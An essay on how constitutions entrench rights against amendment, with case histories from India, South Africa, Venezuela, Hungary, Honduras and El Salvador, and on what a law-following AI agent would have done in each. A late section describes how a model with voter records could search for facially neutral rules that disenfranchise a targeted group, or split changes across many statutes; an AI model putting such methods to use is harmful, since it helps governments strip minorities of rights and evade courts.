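An ordinary statute has the weakest protection against change. In Britain, Parliament can change any law by a simple majority, including the laws on who may vote.

Many constitutions require a supermajority for amendments. Amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, takes two-thirds of both legislative chambers. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. Members of Congress have proposed more than 10,000 amendments, and 27 have been adopted.

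Some constitutions also require voters to approve amendments in a referendum. Australia's constitution can be changed only if a majority of voters nationwide approve, along with majorities in at least four of the six states. A party with a huge parliamentary majority therefore can't rewrite the constitution alone, though a campaign can still persuade voters to approve the change.

Under all these rules, a large enough majority can take something away from a minority. The US Constitution makes one exception in Article V, its amendment clause, which provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Every state has two senators, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has the same vote as California, with about 39 million, and the other 49 states together cannot take that away. But the rule protects states rather than people, and only their equality. An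 amendment that took away the Senate's power to reject bills would arguably leave every state's vote equal.

The strongest form of entrenchment is a provision that cannot be amended. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in their *Introduction* to a collection on European constitutions, call Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law perhaps the most famous example. The article prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters were thinking of the collapse of Germany's previous democracy. Under Article 79(3), an Enabling Act like Hitler's would be void even if every member of parliament voted for it.

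Property is not among the principles that Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects from amendment. Article 14 guarantees property and requires compensation for expropriation, but two-thirds of both chambers could amend it as long as they left the protected principles intact. In 1991, the Constitutional Court heard a case about estates in the Soviet occupation zone. Parliament had written the settlement into the Basic Law, and the court held that this amendment did not violate Article 79(3).

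### How common unamendable provisions are

Yaniv Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that 17 per cent of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 contained unamendable provisions. The share rose to 27 per cent for those enacted between 1945 and 1988, and to 53 per cent between 1989 and 2013.

Many of these provisions protect things other than personal entitlements, so the counts do not show that those entitlements have become safer. France's protects the republican form of government, and Morocco's protect the roles of Islam and the king. Brazil's 1988 constitution, however, prohibits any amendment aimed at abolishing "individual rights and guarantees", which leaves judges to decide what those are. In 1993 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court struck down part of an amendment because it let the government collect a new tax in the year it was created,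 without the notice to taxpayers that the constitution requires. In 2004 the same court, by seven votes to four, upheld an amendment that made retired civil servants pay contributions out of their pensions.

When two laws of equal rank conflict, the later one usually prevails. Roznai argues that a constitution can still limit later amendments because they rank below it. When a people adopts a constitution, it exercises what he calls primary constituent power. A parliament that amends the constitution exercises only a secondary power, which the people have delegated to it, much as a trustee manages someone else's money on fixed terms. Parliament must therefore obey the limits written into the constitution. In Roznai's view, it also may not destroy the constitution's basic principles, even if no clause forbids that. The people remain free to adopt a new constitution, and the Basic Law expressly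 provides for its own replacement in this way.

The theory assumes that the founders spoke for the people better than later legislators do. The legal scholar Adrienne Stone objects that this is often false. In Australia, women and Aboriginal people had no part in writing the constitution in the 1890s, but both can vote on amendments today.

Roznai's theory also poses a problem for anyone who hopes to add a new guarantee of human property before AI gains much influence over lawmaking. An amendment comes from the secondary power, so it cannot make itself unamendable. Roznai's example is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1861 to stop itself from ever abolishing slavery in the states. The states never ratified it, but he argues that a later amendment could have repealed it even if they had. On this view, a new guarantee would be only as secure as the ordinary amendment procedure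 makes it, unless it came as part of a new constitution. The Corwin Amendment also shows that people try to entrench whatever they fear losing, which in this case was slavery.

### India's right to property, 1950 to 1979

India's Supreme Court developed the best-known unwritten limit on constitutional amendments while deciding disputes about land. When India became independent in 1947, landlords called zamindars controlled much of the farmland in the north and east. Many of their families had collected land revenue for the British. The governing Congress party had promised to abolish the zamindars' estates but could not afford to pay them full value for the land.

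India's 1950 constitution made property a fundamental right. It let the state take land for public purposes under a law that either fixed the compensation or set out how to calculate it. Allen's *The Revival of the Right to Property in India* describes this clause as meant to keep judges from reviewing the amount. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told the drafting assembly that courts would intervene only in cases of gross abuse.

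India began shielding some laws from its constitution's fundamental rights soon after adopting it. A land reform law in the state of Bihar paid the owners of small estates up to 20 times their yearly net income, but the owners of the largest only three times. The Patna High Court struck it down in March 1951 for treating owners unequally. In June, Parliament responded with the First Amendment, which added the Ninth Schedule to the constitution. Nobody could challenge a law listed in this schedule for violating fundamental rights. The list began with 13 land laws, and Parliament was still adding to it in 1995, when the *Constitution (78th Amendment) Act, 1995* took the numbering to 284.

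Most amendments to India's constitution needed only two-thirds of those voting in each house of parliament and a majority of each house's full membership, which the Congress party could easily supply. When the Supreme Court insisted on full compensation for property the state took, Parliament amended the constitution again in 1955 to stop courts from judging whether compensation was adequate.

The Golaknath family owned about 500 acres in Punjab, where a state law let each of them keep 30. In *Golaknath v. State of Punjab* (1967), the Supreme Court held by six votes to five that Parliament could not use amendments to take away or reduce fundamental rights. The Court had ruled the opposite in 1951. The new ruling applied only to future amendments, so the family still lost the land above the limit. In 1971 Parliament rewrote the amendment clause to state that it could amend any part of the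 constitution, and replaced the word "compensation" in the property clause with "amount".

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged these changes because the state's land reforms threatened the monastery's estate. After 68 days of hearings, the Supreme Court ruled in April 1973, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any provision, including the fundamental rights, but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". The judges in the majority listed different elements of that structure, including democratic government, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers. Justice H. R. Khanna, whose vote decided the case, wrote that the right to property was not part of the basic structure.

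In 1975 the Court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that put the prime minister's election beyond judicial challenge, and in 1980 it struck down another that barred courts from reviewing amendments.

Between those two rulings, India removed property from its fundamental rights. Indira Gandhi's government had suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, and the government that replaced hers wanted safeguards. In the statement attached to *The Constitution (Forty-Fourth Amendment)* (1978), the law minister, Shanti Bhushan, warned that a "transient majority" could take away fundamental rights. He proposed requiring a referendum, with turnout of at least 51 per cent, for changes that impaired democracy, secularism, fundamental rights, free elections or independent courts. The same bill made property "only a legal right". The upper house, where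 Congress still had a majority, removed the referendum from the bill, but the repeal of the property right passed and took effect in June 1979. Wahi (2021), in *The Right to Property and Economic Development*, notes that property had been the constitution's most amended provision and is the only fundamental right India has abolished.

The replacement, Article 300A, allows the state to deprive a person of property only by authority of law, so an official who seizes a farm has to point to a valid statute. A law-following agent gives an owner roughly the same protection, which ends once parliament passes a statute authorizing the seizure. According to Allen, socialists in the constituent assembly argued in 1949 that a right to property should go no further than this.

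Allen thinks Indian owners lost little in the end. Large landowners had enough local influence to block most redistribution even while Parliament cut back their constitutional rights. After 1978, the Supreme Court gradually rebuilt the right to property out of other provisions, and Allen considers the result at least as strong as the original. If so, owners now depend on an interpretation that a later court could reverse. The basic structure doctrine would help them only indirectly, by keeping elections and courts working, and a fairly elected parliament could still vote for a tax that erodes their savings.

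### Whether an amendment clause can amend itself

In 1971, India's parliament rewrote the constitution's amendment clause by following the procedure in that clause. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, thought it was logically impossible to use a clause's own procedure to change the clause. If he was right, nobody could lawfully weaken an amendment procedure, and everything it protects would be more secure.

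Suber sets out the argument as a short deduction in *Self-Application*. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote of parliament for any amendment, and two-thirds of parliament vote to require a referendum instead.

1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, two-thirds of parliament approve it.
2. Two-thirds of parliament have approved the referendum rule.
3. Therefore the referendum rule is valid, so an amendment is valid if, and only if, the voters approve it.

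The third line contradicts the first. The conclusion of a sound argument cannot contradict one of its premises, so in Ross's view the new rule never becomes law.

Most people would reply that the old rule applied until the vote and the new one applies afterwards. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, discusses a careful version of this reply by the philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, who assigns the two rules to two successive "momentary constitutions". Suber thinks the contradiction remains, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so the old one must stay in the argument as a premise. Ratti adds that Bulygin assumes the new rule replaces the old, which is true only if the new rule repeals it or the legal system already holds that later law prevails. Ross's own solution was to assume a deeper, unwritten norm under which people accept whatever successor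 the current amendment clause designates.

H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A parliament with "continuing" power can make any law at any time, so it cannot bind itself. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can also limit itself, even permanently. British lawyers have traditionally held that their Parliament has continuing power, which is why it has trouble protecting any law from later change.

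Practice has gone against Ross: Suber counts 47 American states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. Suber agrees that self-amendment is contradictory but concludes that this does not make it invalid, because law is what people accept as law rather than a system of logical proofs. An agent that treated law purely as deduction might reject the current amendment rules of most American states, while one that predicted what courts would do would accept them, and would accept a weaker amendment rule just as readily.

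### Repealing the protection first

Lawmakers can get around many entrenched rules in two steps, by first amending the requirement that protects a rule and then changing the rule itself. New Zealand's Electoral Act requires either a referendum or the votes of three-quarters of all members of parliament to change the voting age. In a house of 120 members, that is 90 votes. But the section containing this requirement is not itself entrenched, so 61 members could repeal it and then change the voting age by simple majority.

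Some American law professors think the same method would work on the Senate. An ordinary amendment would first delete the sentence in Article V that requires a state's consent before it loses its equal vote, and a second would then reduce Wyoming's vote. Akhil Amar has called this a "sly scheme". Roznai also rejects it, as a "fraud upon the constitution", and argues that judges should treat every unamendable provision as protecting itself from amendment, because it would otherwise mean very little. Portugal's parliament did something similar in 1989 when it dropped collective ownership from its list of unamendable principles, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change.

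If the formal view is right, both steps are valid and a law-following agent may draft the amendments, but if Roznai is right, the first step is already void. Where no court has ruled, the agent has to guess which view is correct.

A constitution can protect both a right and the ban on amending it. The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, part of the peace agreement that ended the war there in 1995, prohibits any amendment that eliminates or reduces a list of rights, including the right to property, and any amendment of that prohibition. Judges could still interpret "property" narrowly, but the legislature cannot lawfully repeal the ban first and then remove the right. Roznai points out that even where a legislature can repeal the ban, the extra step takes time and forces a public debate about what the legislature is trying to do.

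### How much safety each extra veto adds

A veto point is a person or body that can stop a change in the law by refusing to agree. Suppose a harmful amendment needs the approval of five bodies, and each has a 0.3 chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five approve is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. Now suppose all five rely on the same AI adviser and always do what it recommends. If the adviser favours the amendment with probability 0.3, all five approve with probability 0.3. The constitution still lists five vetoes, but only the adviser's opinion matters, and the risk is more than a hundred times higher.

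Most real cases would fall in between. Let *a* be the chance that a body simply adopts the adviser's recommendation, and suppose that it otherwise decides for itself as before. The chance that all five approve is then

0.3 × [*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*)]⁵ + 0.7 × [0.3(1 − *a*)]⁵

The first term covers the cases in which the adviser favours the amendment, and the second covers the rest.

| Chance that a body adopts the advice (*a*) | Chance that all five approve |
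|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

Each body approves three in ten harmful amendments in every row, so an observer who checked the bodies one at a time would see no change in their behaviour.

Small differences in the chance that a single harmful amendment passes matter for an entitlement that has to last. If someone proposes such an amendment once a year for a century, and the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others, five bodies that decide independently let at least one through with probability 0.22. If the bodies follow the adviser half the time, the probability is 0.97.

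Even before AI, these bodies' decisions were never completely independent, because one party often controls several bodies and the same newspapers and economic shocks influence them all. India's Congress party dominated both houses of parliament and most state governments in the 1950s, so these bodies gave property owners little more protection than a single veto would. Rival parties may instead reject whatever the other side proposes, which makes joint approval even less likely than the multiplied probability. The 0.3 is also invented, and the real figure would vary greatly with the amendment.

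Complete dependence is unlikely too. A government can ask a model for the best case for an amendment while the opposition asks the same model for its hidden drawbacks. Advice would probably also vary where the bodies buy from different suppliers, though the suppliers' products may run on the same base model without officials knowing it.

A shared adviser might also judge amendments better than the bodies it advises. If it approved fewer than one harmful amendment in 400, five bodies that always followed its advice would be safer than five independent ones. The adviser would have to meet that standard even against people trying to manipulate it and against the company that trains it.

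Additional vetoes block good changes as well as harmful ones. If each of five independent bodies has a 0.7 chance of approving a useful reform, it passes only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In 1978, India's upper house used its veto to remove a safeguard for fundamental rights. Keeping one existing body independent may therefore make more sense than creating a sixth. If four of the five always follow the shared adviser and the fifth never consults it, the chance that a harmful amendment passes falls from 0.3 to 0.09.

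## How entrenched protections are evaded by legal means

A government that cannot persuade a body with a veto can sometimes change who sits on it, or replace the constitution that created it. In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar David Landau (2013) gave that name to the use of constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic. Military coups had fallen out of favour, so leaders who wanted to keep power rewrote the rules to make themselves hard to remove, and disabled or packed the courts. The resulting states still hold elections. Landau thought aspiring autocrats could easily avoid the usual legal defences, including the doctrine that lets judges strike down constitutional amendments.

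Landau's later work with Rosalind Dixon, *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), adds judges to the list of tools. It distinguishes a weak form, in which courts merely uphold antidemocratic measures, from a strong form, in which courts undermine democracy themselves, for instance by banning opposition parties. Leaders prefer to act through a court because people associate judicial review with the rule of law and so object less. A law-following agent would normally not object, since a ruling from the highest court settles what the law is.

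Both concepts are about democracy, but they also matter for property, because people who can no longer vote a government out or win against it in court keep their pensions and savings only as long as it lets them.

### Enlarging the Senate in South Africa, 1951 to 1957

The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute, was South Africa's first constitution. In the Cape Province, men of any race could vote if they met property and literacy tests. Section 35 protected registered voters there from being removed from the roll because of their race. Under section 152, Parliament could change that rule only if two-thirds of all members of both houses agreed at a joint sitting. Section 152 protected itself in the same way, so a simple majority could not lawfully repeal the two-thirds requirement first.

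Parliament used this procedure in 1936 to take black voters off the Cape's common roll. The National Party, which came to power in 1948 promising apartheid, also wanted to remove Coloured voters ("Coloured" is the South African term for people of mixed descent). Uys's *The Senate Farce* puts their number at about 40,000, enough to swing several Cape seats. The party did not have a two-thirds majority in Parliament.

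In 1951 South Africa's Parliament passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities in each house. Under the Act, Coloured voters would elect four white members on a separate roll. According to *Transformation in the Judiciary* (2004), a lecture on the history of the South African bench, many people believed that nobody could challenge the Act in court, and an appeal ruling from 1937 supported that view. But in *Harris v Minister of the Interior*, on 20 March 1952, all five appeal judges held the Act void. They reasoned that, for this purpose, "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority.

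The prime minister, D. F. Malan, refused to accept the ruling. In May, Parliament passed a bill turning its own members into a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the appeal judges. The new court overruled them on 27 August while the opposition stayed away. In November the appeal court held unanimously that the new court was just Parliament under another name. Malan's government protested but complied, and Coloured citizens voted on the common roll in the 1953 election. Over the next two years, the government tried and failed to win over enough opposition members for a joint sitting.

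Malan's successor, J. G. Strijdom, went round the obstacle in 1955. The Act protected the two-thirds rule but not the membership of the Senate. The government had 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house and 30 of the 48 in the Senate, which gave it 124 of 207 votes in a joint sitting. It needed 138. If it added *x* loyal senators, it would have enough votes once

124 + *x* ≥ ⅔ (207 + *x*)

which means *x* ≥ 42. The Senate Act raised the upper house to 89 members and let the majority party in each province take all of that province's elected seats. The government could then expect 77 senators, for a total of 171 votes when it needed 166.

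It also raised the appeal court's quorum to eleven in cases about the validity of statutes, and appointed five more judges. In March 1956 the enlarged Parliament validated the 1951 Act and repealed the protection of the Cape vote.

In *Collins v Minister of the Interior*, decided that November and reported in 1957, the appeal court upheld all this by ten votes to one. The court held that the South Africa Act expressly let Parliament alter the Senate and that Parliament's reasons were irrelevant. Even the chief justice, Albert Centlivres, who had written the *Harris* ruling, agreed, so the government would have won without the extra judges. Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, argued that a Senate assembled to supply a two-thirds majority was not a "House of Parliament" in the sense the rule intended, in a passage reprinted in liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*. The government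 twice passed over Schreiner for chief justice. Coloured voters lost their separate seats too in 1970.

### What a law-following agent would have done in South Africa

If an AI agent had kept the voters' roll in the Cape in 1951, its conduct would have depended on how its designers told it to handle unsettled law. If it had reasoned from the text of section 152, it would have refused to prepare a separate roll. If it had used the 1937 precedent to predict how the courts would rule, it would probably have gone ahead, and the first court to hear the case did rule for the government.

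After 20 March 1952, the agent would have kept Coloured voters on the common roll, whatever Malan ordered. On 27 August, a body that a statute described as a court of law overruled the appeal judges. A crude agent that followed the most recent ruling from the highest-ranking court would then have removed the voters from the roll. It would have restored them two days later, when an ordinary court declared the statute invalid. A better agent would have ignored the scheme because it expected the appeal judges to reject it.

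An agent advising the cabinet in 1955 would have had no such reason to refuse. No rule forbade enlarging the Senate, so the agent could have calculated that 42 loyal senators would be enough, drafted the bill and suggested judges to appoint. Schreiner's reading would have given it a reason to refuse, but ten of the eleven judges rejected that reading. From March 1956, the agent in the Cape would have moved the 40,000 names to the new roll.

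Human officials did much the same, which makes South Africa unusually close to a trial of law-following by a whole government. The government obeyed the courts' rulings, and the voters kept their rights for about four years after *Harris*. Opponents of the plan could have stopped it at a general election during that time, but the National Party won more seats than before.

An AI agent that considered why a government wanted to enlarge a legislative chamber might have refused to help South Africa's government enlarge the Senate in 1955. But it might also have refused to help the British government in 1911, which threatened to create hundreds of new peers unless the hereditary House of Lords gave up its veto over bills passed by the elected Commons. The threat worked, and few supporters of democracy regret the result.

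### Replacing the constitution in Venezuela, 1999

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998, but his opponents controlled Congress. Under the 1961 constitution, any constitutional change had to go through Congress. Chávez instead proposed asking voters directly whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. The Supreme Court allowed the referendum in January 1999, although the constitution did not mention such an assembly.

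Voters approved the plan in April, on a turnout below 40 per cent. In July Chávez's supporters won more than nine-tenths of the assembly's seats, far more than their share of the vote. The assembly claimed an original power above the existing constitution, took over much of the work of Congress and began removing judges. The Supreme Court accepted this claim too. In December voters approved the new constitution, which replaced the court, abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election.

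Venezuela's new constitution still guaranteed private property and compensation for expropriation, but owners now depended on judges whom the assembly had installed. Replacing a constitution removes every veto in the old one at once, so it is more powerful than any single amendment. Whether Venezuela's replacement was lawful is debatable, but an AI agent that deferred to the Supreme Court would have helped carry it out at each stage.

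### Changing the rule of change in Hungary, 2010 to 2026

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won 53 per cent of the list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. That was just over two-thirds, enough to amend any part of the constitution.

A rule from the 1990s required four-fifths of the members of Hungary's parliament, or 309 votes, to settle how it would prepare a new constitution. Orbán's majority first deleted that rule by an ordinary two-thirds vote, then prepared the constitution without four-fifths agreement, a two-step route that legal theorists argue about. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) finds that the drafters otherwise largely followed the old procedure, so the new constitution was legally continuous with the old one despite the sharp break in content. Parliament adopted it in April 2011 with only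 the governing parties' votes.

In 2010 Hungary's parliament imposed a 98 per cent tax on large severance payments to public employees, backdated to January. The Constitutional Court struck the tax down in October. Within weeks, parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review tax and budget laws only for violations of a few listed rights, which did not include property. It then passed the tax again and backdated it further. In 2011 the court struck down part of this version by relying on human dignity, which was still on the list. *Abusive Constitutionalism in Hungary* (2023) concludes that Orbán's governments used formal changes to weaken the court first.

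Orbán also wanted to bind his successors. Fidesz passed several hundred "cardinal laws" on subjects such as farmland and the central bank. Under the new constitution, only a two-thirds vote could change these laws, so a rival who won an ordinary majority would have had to govern under them.

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won a constitutional majority in April 2026, so it had enough votes to meet the supermajority requirement that was supposed to protect the cardinal laws from change. *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (Molnár, 2026) reported in June that the new government planned to cut the number of cardinal laws sharply and that the laws on land, the central bank and the state audit office would lose their special status. That month parliament also limited prime ministers to eight years in office. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), the limit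 counts past service, which in practice stops Orbán from returning. In July parliament passed an amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar considers Orbán's puppet (Stan, 2026, *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*, citing Reuters).

Many Hungarians support this programme, though Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports that analysts warn of a backlash. Magyar's party seems aware of the danger in the power it has won. Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, reports that the party plans to follow the new constitution with a more proportional electoral system, which would make two-thirds majorities rarer.

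### Setting aside an unamendable clause in Honduras, 2015

The 1982 constitution of Honduras limited presidents to one term, prohibited amending that limit, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 soldiers expelled President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of planning a new constitution to get around the limit.

Three years later Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015, when Hernández was president, the chamber held that the ban on re-election could not apply because it violated human rights, including freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

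The term-limit clause was protected against amendment, but the protection was useless because nobody amended it. Instead, the Honduran chamber disapplied part of the original constitution, whereas courts elsewhere had struck down amendments for conflicting with a constitution's original principles. Landau and Dixon count the removal of term limits by judges as an example of the strong form of abusive judicial review. An AI agent checking candidates' eligibility would have rejected Hernández in March 2015 and accepted him in May, after the ruling.

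### Amending in one evening in El Salvador, 2025

El Salvador's constitution used to require two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, which put an election between the two votes. It also prohibited amendments to the rules on alternation in the presidency.

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won a supermajority in 2021 and replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber on the new assembly's first day. The new judges then allowed Bukele to seek a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. That April the outgoing assembly approved an amendment that would let a single legislature both pass and ratify constitutional changes by a three-quarters vote. Bukele's party also controlled the next assembly, which ratified the amendment in January 2025 under the slower procedure that the amendment abolished.

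On 31 July 2025 the assembly introduced, passed and ratified a further amendment in one evening, by 57 votes to 3. It allowed unlimited re-election, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting. Bukele is seeking a third term in February 2027, and Salbert (2026), in *Bukele busca 3º mandato após mudar regra que limitava reeleição*, calls him the favourite.

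Bukele answers critics of indefinite re-election by saying that Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and others also allow it, according to Prensa Libre's *Bukele defiende la reelección indefinida tras críticas por la reforma* (2026). That is true of their heads of government, but most of these countries are parliamentary systems, where a majority of members of parliament can dismiss the prime minister at any time. Bukele's argument fits well with what *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (Dixon and Landau, 2021) describes, which is the use of designs from liberal democracies to advance authoritarian projects. An AI agent that compared the re-election amendment with foreign constitutions clause by clause would find nothing unusual in it.

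### Whether AI makes these techniques cheaper, faster or harder to see

The five governments had enough legal skill. József Szájer, a Fidesz politician, boasted of writing Hungary's constitution on his iPad. In South Africa four years passed between the first attempt and the Senate Act, but Uys attributes the delay to Malan's scruples about packing the Senate, which Strijdom did not share, rather than to ignorance. AI would have saved Hungary and South Africa little drafting time, and it could hardly have sped up El Salvador's amendment, which took one evening.

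Packing a chamber or court would also remain expensive and conspicuous, since the new members are people who need seats and salaries. South Africa's enlarged Senate cost £220,000 a year, or £5.50 for each Coloured voter it helped to remove from the common voters' roll. It embarrassed even a columnist on a pro-government newspaper.

AI would probably matter more by helping governments find methods that attract less attention. Section 35 prohibited removing voters because of race, but other criteria could pick out many of the same people. In the nineteenth century, Cape politicians had raised the property and literacy qualifications when they worried about the number of black and Coloured voters. A model with records on every voter could test thousands of facially neutral rules and find the combination that removed most of the targeted voters and few others. AI could also draft laws with little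 effort, which would let a government spread the change over a dozen unremarkable statutes, none of which touched an entrenched clause. A court reviewing each statute separately might find no grounds to strike any of them down.

The hardest part of replacing a constitution is winning elections. Fidesz won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the list vote, so where an electoral system exaggerates victories, persuading a few per cent of voters could be enough to gain power over the whole constitution. In Honduras, AI could have written more convincing reasons for the ruling, but the judges owed their seats to Congress and needed little persuasion. A government seeking a similar ruling from independent judges might gain more from influencing the models those judges consult.

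Defenders can use the same tools. *Beyond Comparative Constitutionalism* (2021) borrows "red teaming" from computer security, where engineers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and urges constitutional lawyers to "think like autocrats". AI makes this exercise easy. If a drafter in 1909 had asked a capable model how a government without two-thirds of Parliament could remove voters from the Cape roll, the drafter would very likely have learned that it could enlarge the Senate, and could have entrenched the Senate's size. Such a gap is harder to close after adoption because closing it usually requires votes from the party that benefits from it.

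### When a people may discard its constitution

Some constitutions should be replaced. South Africans replaced the last apartheid constitution in the 1990s, and a rule that no constitution may ever lose its force would have kept a white minority in power. Braver (2018), in *Putting “Abusive Constitutionalism” and Populism in Perspective*, credits Landau with drawing attention to a real danger but criticises his wariness of assemblies that claim to act for the people. Where the old constitution lets its beneficiaries veto change, reformers may have no lawful route, and a law-following agent would support the beneficiaries.

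Dixon and Landau (2022), in *Healing Liberal Democracies*, point out that governments erode and restore democracies by the same means, including constitutional amendment and replacement. Hungary's two-thirds majorities of 2010 and 2026 had the same formal powers, so an AI agent that checked only procedure would have served both.

Petrov (2024), in *How to Detect Abusive Constitutional Practices*, proposes judging a change by whether it would foreseeably and substantially reduce the government's accountability, because bad intentions are hard to prove. South Africa's Senate Act clearly fails this test, since it supplied the votes to silence 40,000 opponents. Hungary's new term limit is harder to assess because it restricts every future prime minister but also removes the governing party's best-known rival. An AI agent could apply the test, but it would then be making a political forecast and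 could no longer claim to be simply following the law.

Giving courts the power to block amendments does not remove the risk of abuse. After the opposition won Venezuela's legislature in 2015, the Supreme Court, by then loyal to the government, nullified the legislature's powers in a series of rulings examined by Landau and Dixon. Independent judges can overreach as well. In 2008, 411 of the 550 members of Turkey's parliament supported constitutional amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at university. The Constitutional Court struck the amendments down because it thought they violated the unamendable principle of secularism.

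South Africa replaced its constitution in the 1990s within limits agreed in advance. Negotiators first settled on 34 principles, an elected assembly then wrote the constitution, and the new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text complied with the principles. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. Property owners objected that the guarantee of their rights was too weak, but the court found that it met the agreed standard. *Constraining Constitutional Change* (Landau and Dixon 2015) compares this process with those in Venezuela and Bolivia and concludes that limits on replacement can work, but only under demanding political conditions.

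## Why written guarantees depend on a balance of power

The limits on South Africa's new constitution held largely because each side could hurt the other. In the early 1990s the National Party controlled the army and the civil service, while the African National Congress could call mass strikes. Neither could impose a constitution alone, so both had reason to accept a court that held them to the 34 principles. A guarantee is self-enforcing if powerful people keep it because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. People whose work AI has replaced would have less power to enforce a guarantee this way, because withholding their labor would do less harm.

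### Madison's parchment barriers

In *The Federalist 48*, a February 1788 essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison used the term "parchment barriers" for written limits on power backed only by their text. Most states had tried to keep legislators, governors and judges within their powers by defining those powers exactly, and Madison thought this had failed. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury and had changed judges' salaries that the state constitution required to be fixed.

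Madison feared legislatures more than governors, partly because only the legislature could tax and it influenced the pay of everyone in the other branches. He quoted Thomas Jefferson's complaint that Virginia's legislature could take over the work of judges and officials by putting its decisions "into the form of an act of Assembly". The other branches then had to obey those acts, and a law-following agent would have had to obey them too.

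That October, in a letter to Jefferson, Madison extended the argument to bills of rights, which majorities in every state had repeatedly violated. Under a king, he wrote, the people are stronger than the ruler, so a bill of rights can serve as a signal to unite against him. In a republic the majority holds both political and physical power, so a minority has no stronger force to appeal to. Madison still favoured a bill of rights, partly because he expected its principles to become part of "the national sentiment" and so restrain the majority.

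He assumed that a majority of citizens would also have the greater physical force. If machines do the work and the fighting, a human majority could keep its votes but lose the force that backed them.

### How citizens can hold a ruler to a text

Game theorists have worked out when Madison's signal succeeds. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, in which a ruler can survive the anger of one group but not of all groups together. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses the simplest version, with one sovereign and two citizens.

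Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the ruler tries to take property worth 3 from citizen A. Each citizen who resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both join in. Citizen B would lose 1 to protect A's property, so B stays out. A cannot win alone and gives in.

B's choice changes if the ruler might come for B later. Suppose that abandoning A ends any hope of joint resistance, and that the ruler then takes 3 from B each year with probability *q*. If B counts a loss next year as 0.9 of the same loss today, the expected future losses are worth

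3*q* × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 27*q*

B does better by helping A if 27*q* is greater than 1, or *q* is above about 0.037, so a yearly risk of 4 per cent is enough to make B defend A. If B is certain of being safe, A loses the property.

The citizens also need to agree on what counts as an attack, and a written text helps them do so. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution creates "focal points", clear lines that show citizens when to resist together. Such a constitution also lowers the stakes of politics. People who could lose everything under a hostile government may support a coup to prevent it, so a rule such as the American requirement that the state pay for property it takes can make them more willing to accept defeat.

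Weingast applies the 1997 model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II rewrote town charters to weaken the Whig party, and the rival Tories supported him. His successor, James II, then used similar methods against the Tories. In 1688 leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed what a king must not do, which made the next violation easier to recognise.

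Citizens can coordinate to defend one another's rights for generations and still leave other people unprotected. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* finds that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery, and that self-enforcing democracy returned "for white males" after the Civil War.

Guarantees often fail even among people who are able to defend them. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. If they failed at a constant rate, about 1.3 per cent would survive a century (0.5^(100/16) ≈ 0.013). The rate is unlikely to be constant, and the US Constitution has lasted for more than two centuries, but a family that needs its savings protected for a hundred years would be relying on an unusually long-lived constitution.

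### What keeps a commitment in place

Court enforcement is lawyers' usual explanation for why a popular president would obey a constitutional rule that blocks something most voters want. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that this leaves open why people with armies obey judges.

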